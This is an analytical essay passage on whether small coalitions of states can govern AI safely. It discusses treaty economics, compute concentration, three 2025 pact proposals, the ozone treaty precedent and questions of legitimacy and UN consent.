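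Many weak states nonetheless want to keep the veto. The African, Caribbean and Pacific group opposes plurilateral agreements in the WTO reform talks, although two-thirds of its members have joined the one on investment. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as it ought to be* (2026) treats this as an inconsistency. The position may be reasonable, though, because a government can like one agreement and still want to be able to stop the next, particularly if richer countries will write it. It may also value a veto it never uses, because others have to listen to a state that could use one. Small delegations complained at the October meeting that the reform talks had too many sessions for them to attend, so even this influence depends on having enough staff.

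### Who would hold the veto at the UN

People who want the UN to approve AI pacts often want to help poor countries. But the Security Council, which already has to authorise the use of force by regional organisations, is the UN body that could impose an approval rule, and no country in Africa or Latin America has a veto there. The veto holders are the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, along with Britain and France, which have smaller AI industries, and Russia, whose industry is smaller still. India, Japan, Germany, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates have significant AI ambitions but no veto.

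If AI pacts needed the Security Council's consent, China or Russia could block an agreement among the G7 countries to restrict chip exports or set common limits on training. The United States could block a safety pact between China and its partners. Any of the five permanent members could block an agreement among African states to impose duties on foreign AI companies, and the government of a company's home country would have a reason to. No African state could block a pact between the United States and China. An approval rule meant to protect outsiders from the strongest AI powers would therefore let those powers block everyone else's agreements.

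The United States and China would not be quite free from control, because they could block each other and the other three permanent members would have a say. Russia could have stopped the US–China incident channel. It has less to lose than either of them from a slow start in AI safety cooperation, and it has many grievances about sanctions, so it would be well placed to demand concessions in return for its approval. Britain and France could in theory do the same, though as American allies they would probably ask for less.

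The General Assembly would distribute power very differently, because each state has one vote and important decisions need two-thirds of those voting. If all 193 members voted, that would be 129 votes. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so if it held together it could approve or reject any AI pact without Western votes. It would be nearly impossible for one state to hold up a pact to extract concessions, though a bloc still could. But the Assembly's vote would be only a recommendation unless a new treaty made it binding.

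## Whether a small group can make AI safer on its own

A pact that wins approval, or doesn't need it, may still not make anyone safer. How much it achieves depends largely on how many actors must take part, which varies greatly with its aim. Two laboratories can improve a test for dangerous behaviour by themselves, but two governments cannot keep a dangerous model off the internet if a company in a third country publishes it.

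### Whose effort counts

Economists call a benefit a *public good* if its suppliers cannot exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. The economist Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods partly by whose contribution matters.

Some global public goods depend on *total effort*, the sum of what all states do. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a few large emitters can slow climate change considerably without the rest. Others depend on the *best single effort*. One mission that deflected an asteroid would protect every country, and Barrett notes that states can supply goods like this "unilaterally or minilaterally". With a *weakest-link* good, the state that does least sets the level for everyone. The world was free of smallpox only after Somalia, the last country with natural infections, stopped them in 1977.

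Progress in safety research depends mostly on the best single effort. If one laboratory found a reliable way to check whether a model was hiding its intentions, and published it, every developer could use it. But a developer that didn't use it would be no safer, so the full benefit would depend on every developer adopting it.

The value of shared testing depends more on everyone's total effort, because more testers can cover more models, languages and kinds of harm. A single institute that finds a flaw can also warn all the others. Members benefit from a common protocol as soon as two of them use it, so testing is the easiest of these aims for a small group to pursue.

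Limits on training are harder to classify because their effect depends on the type of danger. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18 percent. If seven of them sign a pact and cut their own risk to 0.5 percent, the total falls to about 9 percent. On these assumptions, a partial pact halves the danger, as expected for a total-effort good. But if one of the three outsiders is certain to build a system that nobody can control, the pact only delays the outcome.

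Preventing the misuse of open models is close to a pure weakest-link problem. A company that releases an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then copy and alter the model, and the company cannot recall it. If the model can help criminals attack hospital networks, the caution of other developers makes little difference. However, only developers capable of building such a model affect this risk, and there may be just a few of them at any given time.

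| Aim | Whose effort counts | Who has to take part | What one outsider can spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The best team's, then every developer's when it comes to using the results | One good laboratory to make the discovery | Only the safety of its own models |
| Shared testing | Everyone's, added together | Two or more testers | Little, though its own models may go untested |
| Limits on training | Everyone's added together, or the weakest link's, depending on the danger | Most large developers, or all capable ones | Possibly everything |
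| Preventing misuse of open models | The weakest link's | Every developer able to build such a model | Everything, by publishing once |

### Agreements that enforce themselves

Even when a small group could do some good, its members have to want to stay in it, because no world police force can make a government keep a promise. FAO, discussing environmental treaties, points out that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice but cannot force the offender to defend itself there or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore must be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

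Barrett (1999) describes the underlying difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which all players end up worse off when each pursues its own interest. In the 1990s he and other economists worked out how large a treaty could be under these conditions. In the simplest version of the model, identical countries each choose whether to restrain themselves. Restraint lowers a country's own payoff by *c* and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by *b*. Because *b* is smaller than *c*, no country restrains itself alone, though all would be better off if every country did.

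Countries first decide whether to sign, and the signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group. When one member of a group of *k* restrains itself, it gives up *c* and each member receives a benefit of *b*, for a total of *kb*. Restraint is worthwhile for the group only if *kb* is at least *c*, and the stable group has the smallest *k* for which this is true.

Suppose there are ten countries, with *c* = 10 and *b* = 4. A group of two would do nothing, because each act of restraint would bring its members 8 in total, less than the 10 that the restrained country gives up. A group of three would gain 12 from each act, so its members go ahead. Each member receives 4 from its own restraint and 8 from the other two, and gives up 10, for a net gain of 2. If one quit, the other two would stop as well and it would lose that gain, so no member quits. A fourth country stays out because it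 already receives 12 without restraining itself, and if it joined it would receive 16 and give up 10, leaving 6.

The pact is stable but achieves little. Its three members gain 2 each and the seven outsiders gain 12 each, for a total of 90. If all ten countries restrained themselves, each would gain 30, for a total of 300.

Lowering the benefit makes the group larger. With *b* = 1.2, a group needs at least nine members for them to gain from restraint, so the treaty is nearly universal. The world gets 18 out of a possible 20, but even 20 is a small gain. Large groups hold together when cooperation matters least, which economists call the paradox of international agreements.

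The paradox also appears in the richer model of *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022), where countries choose emissions and clean-up separately and treaty members move before outsiders. When emissions bring substantial benefits and cause substantial damage, and clean-up is expensive, only small groups are stable. Large groups are stable when clean-up is much cheaper, but countries could then get the same benefits by acting alone. If the same is true of AI, a cheap precaution such as logging what agents do might spread without a treaty, while few countries would sign up to a costly one such as a long halt in training.

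The model leaves out a lot about real governments, which differ widely, deal with one another for decades, and can retaliate against a member that cheats. The number of countries that matter for AI may also be very small. If only three countries could train a dangerous system, the stable group of three would include all of them and capture the whole gain. How much a small group can achieve on AI therefore depends heavily on how many actors there are.

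### When one actor can undo the gain

In Barrett's model, outsiders cannot destroy the benefits of restraint. But an unrestrained outsider might do so, for example by building the system that the members had agreed not to build. If the chance of this is 50 percent, the expected benefit of each act of restraint to each country falls from 4 to 2, and a group needs five members before restraint leaves them better off.

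| Chance that an outsider undoes the gain | Expected benefit of each act of restraint, per country | Smallest group for which restraint pays, out of ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| 25 percent | 3 | 4 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 5 |
| 75 percent or more | 1 or less | 10, so that no outsider is left |

If an outsider is certain to undo the gain, nine members each bear a cost of 10 and receive nothing. If all ten countries join, each still gains 30. No country then has reason to free-ride, because leaving would lose it 40 in benefits and save it only 10. The remaining problem is trust, since no country wants to restrain itself unless it expects all the others to do the same. If a country thinks each of the nine others will independently keep its word with the same probability, that probability must be at least 86 percent for restraint to be worthwhile. If only one other country could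 undo the gain and the benefit were still 40, 25 percent would be enough. Unanimous consent is improbable among many states for the same reason, because the probabilities that each will agree are multiplied together.

The case for a pact between two AI powers is stronger than it first appears if nobody else can undermine it. Even rivals who distrust each other can then rationally agree on restraint, though they would be foolish to do so if a dozen others could spoil the agreement.

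### Where the computing power is

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere, estimates that about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, 15 percent in China and 5 percent in the EU. A pact between the United States and China would therefore cover about 90 percent, and adding the EU would bring it to 95 percent. A pact of democracies alone would leave out China's 15 percent.

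The estimates use Epoch AI's October 2025 data on known computing clusters, so they omit secret facilities, and the shares may have changed since. Percentages also understate what a small share can do. The memo's chart gives the G7 countries other than the United States the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, against 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. If linked together and run at half capacity, those 79,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, a hundred times the limit in the strictest of the proposals discussed below. A weakest-link danger depends on whether an outsider has enough chips for one dangerous run, and a few percent of the world total may be plenty.

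Control over the supply of chips is even more concentrated. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describes the supply chain. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all the processors in a couple of Taiwanese plants, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the specialised memory. China is trying to develop its own replacement for each step, but progress is slow. A group that included the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could keep outsiders from replacing their chips as they wore out. The same five could do much less on their own about ozone depletion or overfishing.

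### How long a lead lasts

How much time a small pact gains depends on leakage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone halted development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, without enforcement anywhere else, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These rough estimates from late 2025 cover the time others would need to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how much further off a truly dangerous system is.

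Open-weight models shorten the lead. Abecassis and colleagues say that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain capabilities, with a lag of only three months, but elsewhere they say that open models trail by more than six. Both figures can be right if the first refers to the best cases. They also expected the gap to widen, because security agencies would press companies not to release the most capable models. More recent benchmark scores confirm a gap but don't show its length, because index points do not convert into months. In September 2026 Xiaomi gave its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro a score of 46 on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, according to SiliconANGLE. Artificial Analysis scored the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

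Even a six-month lead has some value. If testers found that a closed model could break into a common type of hospital software, its developer could warn the manufacturers, who could fix the flaw before an open model reached the same level. This works only if members of the pact share what they find and defenders act quickly. A lead helps less against dangers that have no quick fix, such as help with biological weapons.

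Better training methods also make any limit on computing power less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power could match their present models in a little over four years. A developer without access to the leaders' research and short of chips for experiments would presumably take longer.

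The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a few researchers who moved abroad could greatly help an AI programme outside the pact, since few people can advance the frontier. It also worries that governments might secretly move forbidden work to countries without inspections. Unregulated companies could also sell cheaper AI services than their competitors inside the pact, who would then lobby their governments to leave.

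Restraint might even make outsiders less careful. In the example of the ten developers, a pact of seven cut the yearly chance of disaster from 18 to 9 percent. If the three outsiders responded by doubling their risk to 4 percent each, the total would be about 15 percent, so the pact would still help a little. At 6 percent each, it would be about 20 percent, higher than with no pact. Nobody has measured how outsiders would respond, and the example only shows that their response matters as much as the members' promises.

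### Three designs

Three proposals from 2025 illustrate how differently a small group can deal with these problems.

#### A halt led by two governments

Scher and colleagues treat artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, as a weakest-link danger. They consider a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable and think one reckless project anywhere would be enough to cause it. Their draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve them in writing. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. The agreement would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build.

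The limit is low, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using the models whose weights are public, so they propose a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of these models.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the coalition. It could act only by consensus, and any member could veto a decision of the technical staff. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council alone would decide whether to adopt them. The case for this is that the two countries matter most and that a pact with fewer decision-makers can change faster.

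A veto can block tighter limits as well as looser ones. The head of the technical staff could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If methods kept improving despite the research ban, one government's veto could keep in place a limit that no longer matched the danger.

States outside the coalition would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, though according to the draft's commentary members could end that access too. The draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force against a state that tried to build superintelligence. A member may leave with a year's notice but must first give up or disable its large clusters. In terms of Barrett's model, these rules make both staying out and leaving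 worse for a state than restraint.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds rewards, including access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help for poorer countries and a rule that the rich founders pay for most of the early monitoring. The founders' payments help because monitoring costs the most when a pact is small and has many outsiders to watch.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not exist, and they outline a path in stages. The first is a joint declaration by the two heads of state. The second adds secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. Limits and inspections come only after that. The US–China incident channel resembles the communication channels in the second stage, but its published terms don't mention training runs.

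One assumption in the draft now looks weaker. In August 2025 its drafters thought that existing models, if left running, could do little to bring superintelligence closer, so limits on training would be enough. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research that August under human supervision, according to a rating that other Claude models helped produce. If existing models can do the forbidden research, inspectors have to monitor constantly what the chips are used for, which Scher and colleagues expected to be far more intrusive.

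#### A treaty that pauses only after a bad result

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only if they accepted audits during training. Government AI institutes would test the models at intervals they approved, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors would examine developers' security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused.

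The treaty would have to include the United States and China, and ideally it would cover military models too. It would have no Executive Council. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set and revise the threshold, and leave enforcement to each state. They suggest an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. They expect trade and benefit sharing to be the best ways to attract members.

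A conditional duty costs less than a halt, which matters in Barrett's model. Suppose that testing costs a country 1, and that one time in five the tests lead to a pause costing 10. The expected cost is 3. If the tests caught every dangerous model, the benefit would still be 4, and a single country would gain by adopting the duty alone. If they caught half, the benefit would be 2, and a group of two would be enough. This ignores the weakest-link problem, in which an outsider that doesn't test could still cause the disaster.

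The design depends heavily on the tests, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are immature. They quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, and changing the wording of a prompt can alter a model's score considerably. They also found little agreement about the threshold, with earlier proposals for international agreements ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. A treaty at the low end would have to bind small laboratories in many countries, while one at the high end might need only a few governments.

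It is also unclear what would happen if the institutes disagreed. An institute can usually get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so China would have to rely on American tests of American models, and the United States on Chinese tests of Chinese models. The existing network of institutes would be of little help because China is not a member.

#### A joint project of middle powers

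Abecassis and colleagues want countries outside the two leading powers, which they call "AI bridge powers", to build advanced models together. (Adrien Abecassis, the memo's first-named author, is not David Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement on superintelligence.) Their main concern is dependence on American or Chinese models. A country that relies on them may lose access or have its data copied, and one that avoids them may fall behind.

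One estimate, published with a warning that its figures are unreliable, puts the hardware for a leading computing cluster at about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and a single leading training run at about $6.6 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected runs of $5 to 10 billion as early as 2026. By either estimate, most countries could not afford the cost alone. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which a shared project could build on, but the partners would still buy most of their chips from American companies.

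The project's other resource is people. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how many researchers the project could draw on, because it includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return. The project would have a few central sites, and its members would share costs and licences. Its managers could act quickly under the supervision of the member states. The models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker.

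A joint project suits a small group very well as a way to produce safety research. The members need nobody else's consent, outsiders cannot undo a discovery, and the memo makes reliable AI a central aim. The project's contribution to restraint is more doubtful. If it reached the frontier, a halt would need the agreement of one more actor, and there would be one more set of weights to steal. Abecassis and colleagues would reply that the members would gain the bargaining power to shape global rules, and that a responsible project might draw talent away from careless ones. Members could make that reply more convincing by promising in advance to obey any limits that the United States and China accepted.

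| | Draft agreement on superintelligence | Conditional treaty | Middle-power project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Stop dangerous development | Pause it when tests show unacceptable risk | Build advanced models without depending on others |
| Who has to join | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | The United States and China | Enough middle powers to pay for it |
| Who decides | The two powers, by consensus | AI institutes judge, states enforce | Member states supervise appointed managers |
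| Treatment of outsiders | No chips, then sanctions and possibly force | Trade incentives to join | Possible partnership on lighter terms |
| Role for a global body | None required, though members may appeal to the Security Council | Perhaps inspections | None |

None of the three needs a global body to begin. The first two eventually need worldwide or nearly worldwide membership, because their members cannot be safe while a capable developer remains outside. So the prospects of these pacts depend on whether small agreements tend to grow.

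### Building blocks and stumbling blocks

Trade economists have argued for decades over whether regional agreements help or hinder global ones. In 1991 Jagdish Bhagwati, an economist at Columbia University, called the two possibilities "building blocks" and "stumbling blocks", and he worried mostly about the second. A company protected inside a trading bloc has a reason to oppose opening the bloc to the world, and a government with good access to its neighbours' markets may care less about a global deal.

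The opposite can also happen. In the 1990s Richard Baldwin, another trade economist, described a domino effect. When a bloc grows, exporters shut out of it press their governments to join, and each new member makes exclusion more costly for those still outside.

Evidence from trade agreements supports both sides. Nuno Limão found in 2006 that the United States cut its tariffs for the whole world less on goods for which it already gave some countries special terms. In 2008 Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas studied ten Latin American countries and found the reverse: countries that cut tariffs for partners in a free-trade area tended to cut them for outsiders afterwards. They did not find this effect in customs unions, whose members must set their outside tariffs together. The difference suggests that members of a bloc are more likely to cut tariffs for outsiders when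 each can do so alone.

That result is awkward for the draft agreement on superintelligence, under which neither power can change anything without the other. Both would also have something to lose by admitting more states to the Council. A pact between the United States and China could also become a stumbling block in more ordinary ways. It could use up negotiators' limited time, and the two governments might settle on definitions that suit their own companies, which every later treaty would then have to start from. Other governments, if denied chips, might build their own chip industries, which would make the next agreement harder to enforce.

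A small pact that works is the most convincing way to show doubters that verification is possible. It also gives inspectors experience and lets latecomers adopt a tested set of rules instead of negotiating one. But none of this would persuade free-riders to join. In Barrett's model, the fourth country already understands the pact and stays out because it is better off outside.

### How the ozone treaty grew

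The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a treaty that overcame free-riding. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987, and it now has 198 parties, including every UN member.

The Montreal Protocol had three features that matter here. It could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-destroying gases, so no country had to act until most of the large consumers had joined. It also required members to stop importing the gases from non-members, and later to stop exporting the gases to them and importing products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the ban if the parties determined that it was fully complying with the limits. Finally, poorer countries got ten extra years to make their cuts, and in 1990 the members created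 a fund to help pay for those cuts. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Barrett's numbers can illustrate why the trade measures helped. Suppose there are still ten countries with a cost of 10 and a benefit of 4, but whenever a member stops trading with an outsider, both lose 2. If only three countries joined, each would lose 14 in trade, and they would give up. But if seven have joined, an eighth country gets 14 by staying out and 18 by joining, so it joins, and the last two follow. Once all ten are in, no trade is cut and each country gets 30, while a country that left would get 18. The minimum of 11 ratifications also helped, since trade measures become attractive only after enough countries have signed.

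AI chips might make it easier for a small group to make AI safer. If members controlled the chip supply and a ban on selling to outsiders hurt only the outsiders, a fifth country would gain by joining once four had joined. This is the strongest economic argument for building an AI pact around chips, but it assumes that outsiders cannot smuggle chips or make their own. In the 1990s, smugglers brought banned ozone-destroying gases into the United States even though the Montreal Protocol was working.

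The ozone case was also easier in ways that an AI pact cannot copy. American officials had estimated that cutting the gases would benefit the United States even if no other country followed. Chemical companies were developing substitutes that they could sell, whereas companies restrained by a limit on AI training would have no ready substitute. Inspectors could measure the gases, and a member that emitted a little too much did only a little damage, so a partial treaty was worth having from the start. If the danger from AI is a weakest-link problem, a pact may also have to grow much faster than the ozone treaty, which took about two decades to include every country.

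### A partnership that joined a larger club

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is the closest thing AI has to a finished example of how a small group grows. Canada and France proposed it in 2018. The United States was the last G7 country to accept it, in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented it as a way for democracies to shape the technology in response to China's example. It began that June with 14 countries and the EU, and its experts worked on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. The OECD hosted its secretariat in Paris from the start.

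By the end of 2023 GPAI had 28 countries and the EU as members. Much of its work overlapped with the OECD's own work on AI, and in July 2024 the members agreed in New Delhi to merge the two. All OECD countries became members, on an equal footing with the six GPAI countries outside the OECD, which included India, Brazil and Senegal. That brought the total to 44 countries.

GPAI was in one sense a building block, since its membership tripled in four years and two overlapping bodies became one. But it did not become a global body. China was never a member, and Senegal was the only African country. Members had to support the OECD's AI principles, which are not binding, so joining committed them to very little. Scholefield and colleagues list GPAI among the initiatives that many researchers consider insufficient, since much of this work rests on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Barrett's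 model would predict that a group can grow quickly when it requires almost nothing of its members. GPAI offers no evidence about whether a group that limited AI training would also grow quickly.

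## Who is entitled to a say in a small group's agreement

GPAI grew without much protest because it required little of anyone. A group that capped AI training or cut off chip sales would face harder questions from countries outside it. They could ask what gave its members the right to make such decisions, and proof that the decisions worked would only partly answer that question.

### Participation, procedure and results

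Philosophers mostly study whether an arrangement has the right to make rules, the normative side of legitimacy. Political scientists more often study whether people believe it has that right, partly because a government that rejects a pact's authority is less likely to stop its companies from evading it. People might see a useful safety pact as illegitimate because they have heard only from its opponents, or support an undeserving one because it was well advertised.

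Arguments about either side usually appeal to participation, procedure or results. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished government *by* the people from government *for* the people. Under the first, citizens may accept a rule because they or their representatives helped make it, and under the second, because it solves a problem they have. Vivien Schmidt, who studies the European Union, added the procedure in between, which officials can conduct openly and fairly or secretively and with bias. Courts depend heavily on fair procedure, because few litigants choose their judge and about half of them lose.

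A secret agreement between two governments that averted a disaster could be defended only by its results. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI, by contrast, has very wide participation but few results so far. Egriselda López, one of its first Co-Chairs, attributed the session's standing to "an open and participatory process", which included six months of consultations beforehand, according to IT-Online (2026).

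At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI rules. She replied that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", and added that nobody could build the UN again today (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). That is a reason to keep the UN, but it doesn't make agreement there any quicker.

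### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

The traditional test of an international agreement is whether states consented to it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane called this test too weak. Many governments do not represent their people, and a poor state may sign because staying out would harm it too much. But they also thought that no existing institution would pass a test of worldwide democracy, so they looked for a standard between the two, with bodies such as the WTO in mind.

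On their account, an institution is legitimate if its officials are morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and if people have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. This is a lower bar than justice. Their standard has several parts:

- Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution.
- It must not persist in serious injustices, such as violations of the least disputed human rights.
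- It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
- Its conduct must not depart badly from its own stated aims and procedures.
- Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge all this, and to contest the institution's goals and the terms on which it answers for them.

This standard does not require every affected state to have a vote, so a small group could meet it. Its members would have to show what the realistic alternative to their agreement was. A five-state testing pact would compare well if the alternative was no rules at all, but less well if a universal treaty was achievable.

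Openness is probably the hardest requirement for a security pact to meet. The US–China incident channel has no published rules, so nobody outside the two governments can check whether they use it as intended. Arguably, the requirement doesn't apply to the channel, because two governments that promise to alert each other do not claim to rule anyone else. That exemption would not cover the draft agreement on superintelligence, under which two powers could deny chips to other states and, as a last resort, attack their data centres.

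### The argument for a global say

Speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. Someone who wanted the UN to approve small-group pacts could develop that thought into an argument:

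1. AI pacts affect people outside them.
2. People are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them.
3. Only a universal body can give outsiders that say.
4. So a pact needs the consent of a universal body.

#### Do pacts affect outsiders?

Small-group agreements differ in how much they affect outsiders, so an argument that treats them all alike will be wrong about some of them. If Japan and the UK agree to record their test results in the same format, a farmer in Peru will never notice. A promise to warn each other about rogue AI agents may affect outsiders slightly, and mostly for the better. A refusal to rent computing power to non-members affects them a great deal.

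Governments also affect outsiders when they make no pact. A country that leaves its developers unregulated exposes the whole world to whatever they release, yet it needs nobody's permission. If only pacts needed UN consent, two governments would find it easier to race each other than to agree on restraint. A defender of requiring UN consent could reply that national AI policies should be accountable to the world too, but that is a much broader claim, and few governments would accept it for their own policies.

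#### Does being affected give people a say?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick offered a well-known counterexample to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice matters greatly to all of them, but none of them gets a vote on it. Robert Goodin, a political theorist with some sympathy for the principle, argued in 2007 that a strict version would give everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone.

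One way to narrow the principle is to count only people whom a rule binds or coerces, which would leave out most people outside a pact. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed another way in 2010, which is to share power in proportion to what each person has at stake. On that view, a country that hosts large data centres would have a stronger claim to influence a pact on renting computing power than a country that has none.

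The principle looks strongest when survival is at stake. If a pact let its members take a risk that might kill people everywhere, everyone would be affected, and the comparison with a marriage proposal would fail. Similarly, Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that many developing countries have hospitals with little spare capacity and weak defences against cyberattacks, so an AI-assisted epidemic or intrusion could hurt them more than it hurt the countries that wrote the rules.

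#### Can only a universal body provide it?

Giving every state one vote does not represent people equally. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 129 least populous members, with less than a tenth of the world's population between them, could form a two-thirds majority of the whole Assembly. Weighting votes by population would remove that problem but would give China and India together about a third of the votes.

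Many of those governments also do not answer to their people. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, classed 91 countries as autocracies and 88 as democracies in its 2025 report. By its count, the autocracies held 72 percent of the world's population. An ambassador's vote may be weak evidence of what people in such a country think of an AI pact. People in Taiwan have no ambassador at the UN.

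A pact's members could also consult regional organisations, hold public hearings, or publish a draft and answer comments on it. None of these would reach everyone, but each might reach people whom a vote among governments would miss. The UN does not always reach those people either. In July 2026 its telecommunications agency, the ITU, helped launch an AI commission of more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Civil society groups and academics had no seats, and Stokel-Walker reports that campaigners protested in an open letter.

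Defenders of the UN can fairly answer that no other body tries to include every state. A pact's members can also easily run their own consultation badly, because they choose whom to ask and when to stop listening.

#### Does a say mean a veto?

Even if all the earlier steps were true, the conclusion would follow only if a say were worthless without the power to refuse. Most people do not believe this in ordinary life. For example, residents can object to a planned factory, demand reasons and sometimes take the developer to court, but no single neighbour can forbid it.

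Outsiders can also lose from waiting. In the example of a pact among seven of ten AI developers, which uses invented figures, the chance of a disaster during an 18-month wait for approval would be about 26 percent, against 13 percent if the pact started at once. Most of the people exposed to that extra risk would live outside the pact. The claim that the pact lowered the danger would come from its members, so outsiders would have good reason to want someone else to check it, but the check needn't delay the pact.

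A narrower argument still holds. If a pact exposes people to serious harm, they are entitled to know about the pact, to object before or soon after it starts, and to get an answer. Whether they are ever entitled to stop it depends on how bad the harm is and what would happen without the pact.

### What people accept

Surveys can test the argument's assumption about how much people care about participation, though they cannot settle who has the right to decide. Climate agreements are the best place to look because governments have pursued them through both universal talks and small clubs.

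In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve published an experiment with 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared imaginary climate agreements whose features varied at random, including the cost to a household, how countries shared the cost, the penalty for missing a target and the number of countries taking part (20, 80 or 160 out of 192). Support rose with the number of participating countries in all four places surveyed, and fell as the cost went up.

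This preference seems to count against small groups, but how much depends on the reason for it. Respondents may have thought that a wider agreement was fairer, or that it would work better and keep other countries from free-riding on theirs. Bechtel and Scheve considered their results consistent with a concern for both reciprocity and effectiveness. Limiting carbon dioxide depends on the total effort of all countries, so people are right to want many of them to take part. If respondents were told that two countries had most of the AI computing power, they might worry less about including the other 191 in an AI agreement.

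A 2019 survey experiment by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg found that both the procedures and the performance of international bodies affected how legitimate people thought they were. The experiment ran in four countries in different parts of the world and varied its descriptions of bodies for the economy, security and climate. A wider range of qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies and especially climate bodies. An AI pact could fall into any of these three areas, so its framing might affect how people judged it.

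Involving people other than diplomats also seems to make policymaking more legitimate in the public's eyes. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer reported in 2013 that respondents considered global climate policymaking more legitimate when civil society groups took part. A small pact could include such groups without inviting another state.

In another set of experiments, with almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that criticism of international organisations changed opinion more than praise did. Messages from governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves. If the US government criticises a Chinese-led AI body, or the Chinese government criticises an American-led one, that body's own publicity is unlikely to repair the damage.

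General trust in the UN is moderate. Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 35 countries in 2024, and in the median country 58 percent had a favourable view of the UN and 31 percent an unfavourable one. Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared surveys of elites and citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, and found that elites had more confidence in all six international organisations studied. Diplomats may therefore overestimate how much a UN endorsement would reassure the public.

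Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and about three-quarters wanted international laws on AI. Such laws could come from a UN treaty, a pact between two powers or anything in between, so the result shows demand for cooperation but not whom people would trust to arrange it.

### The UN and the developing countries

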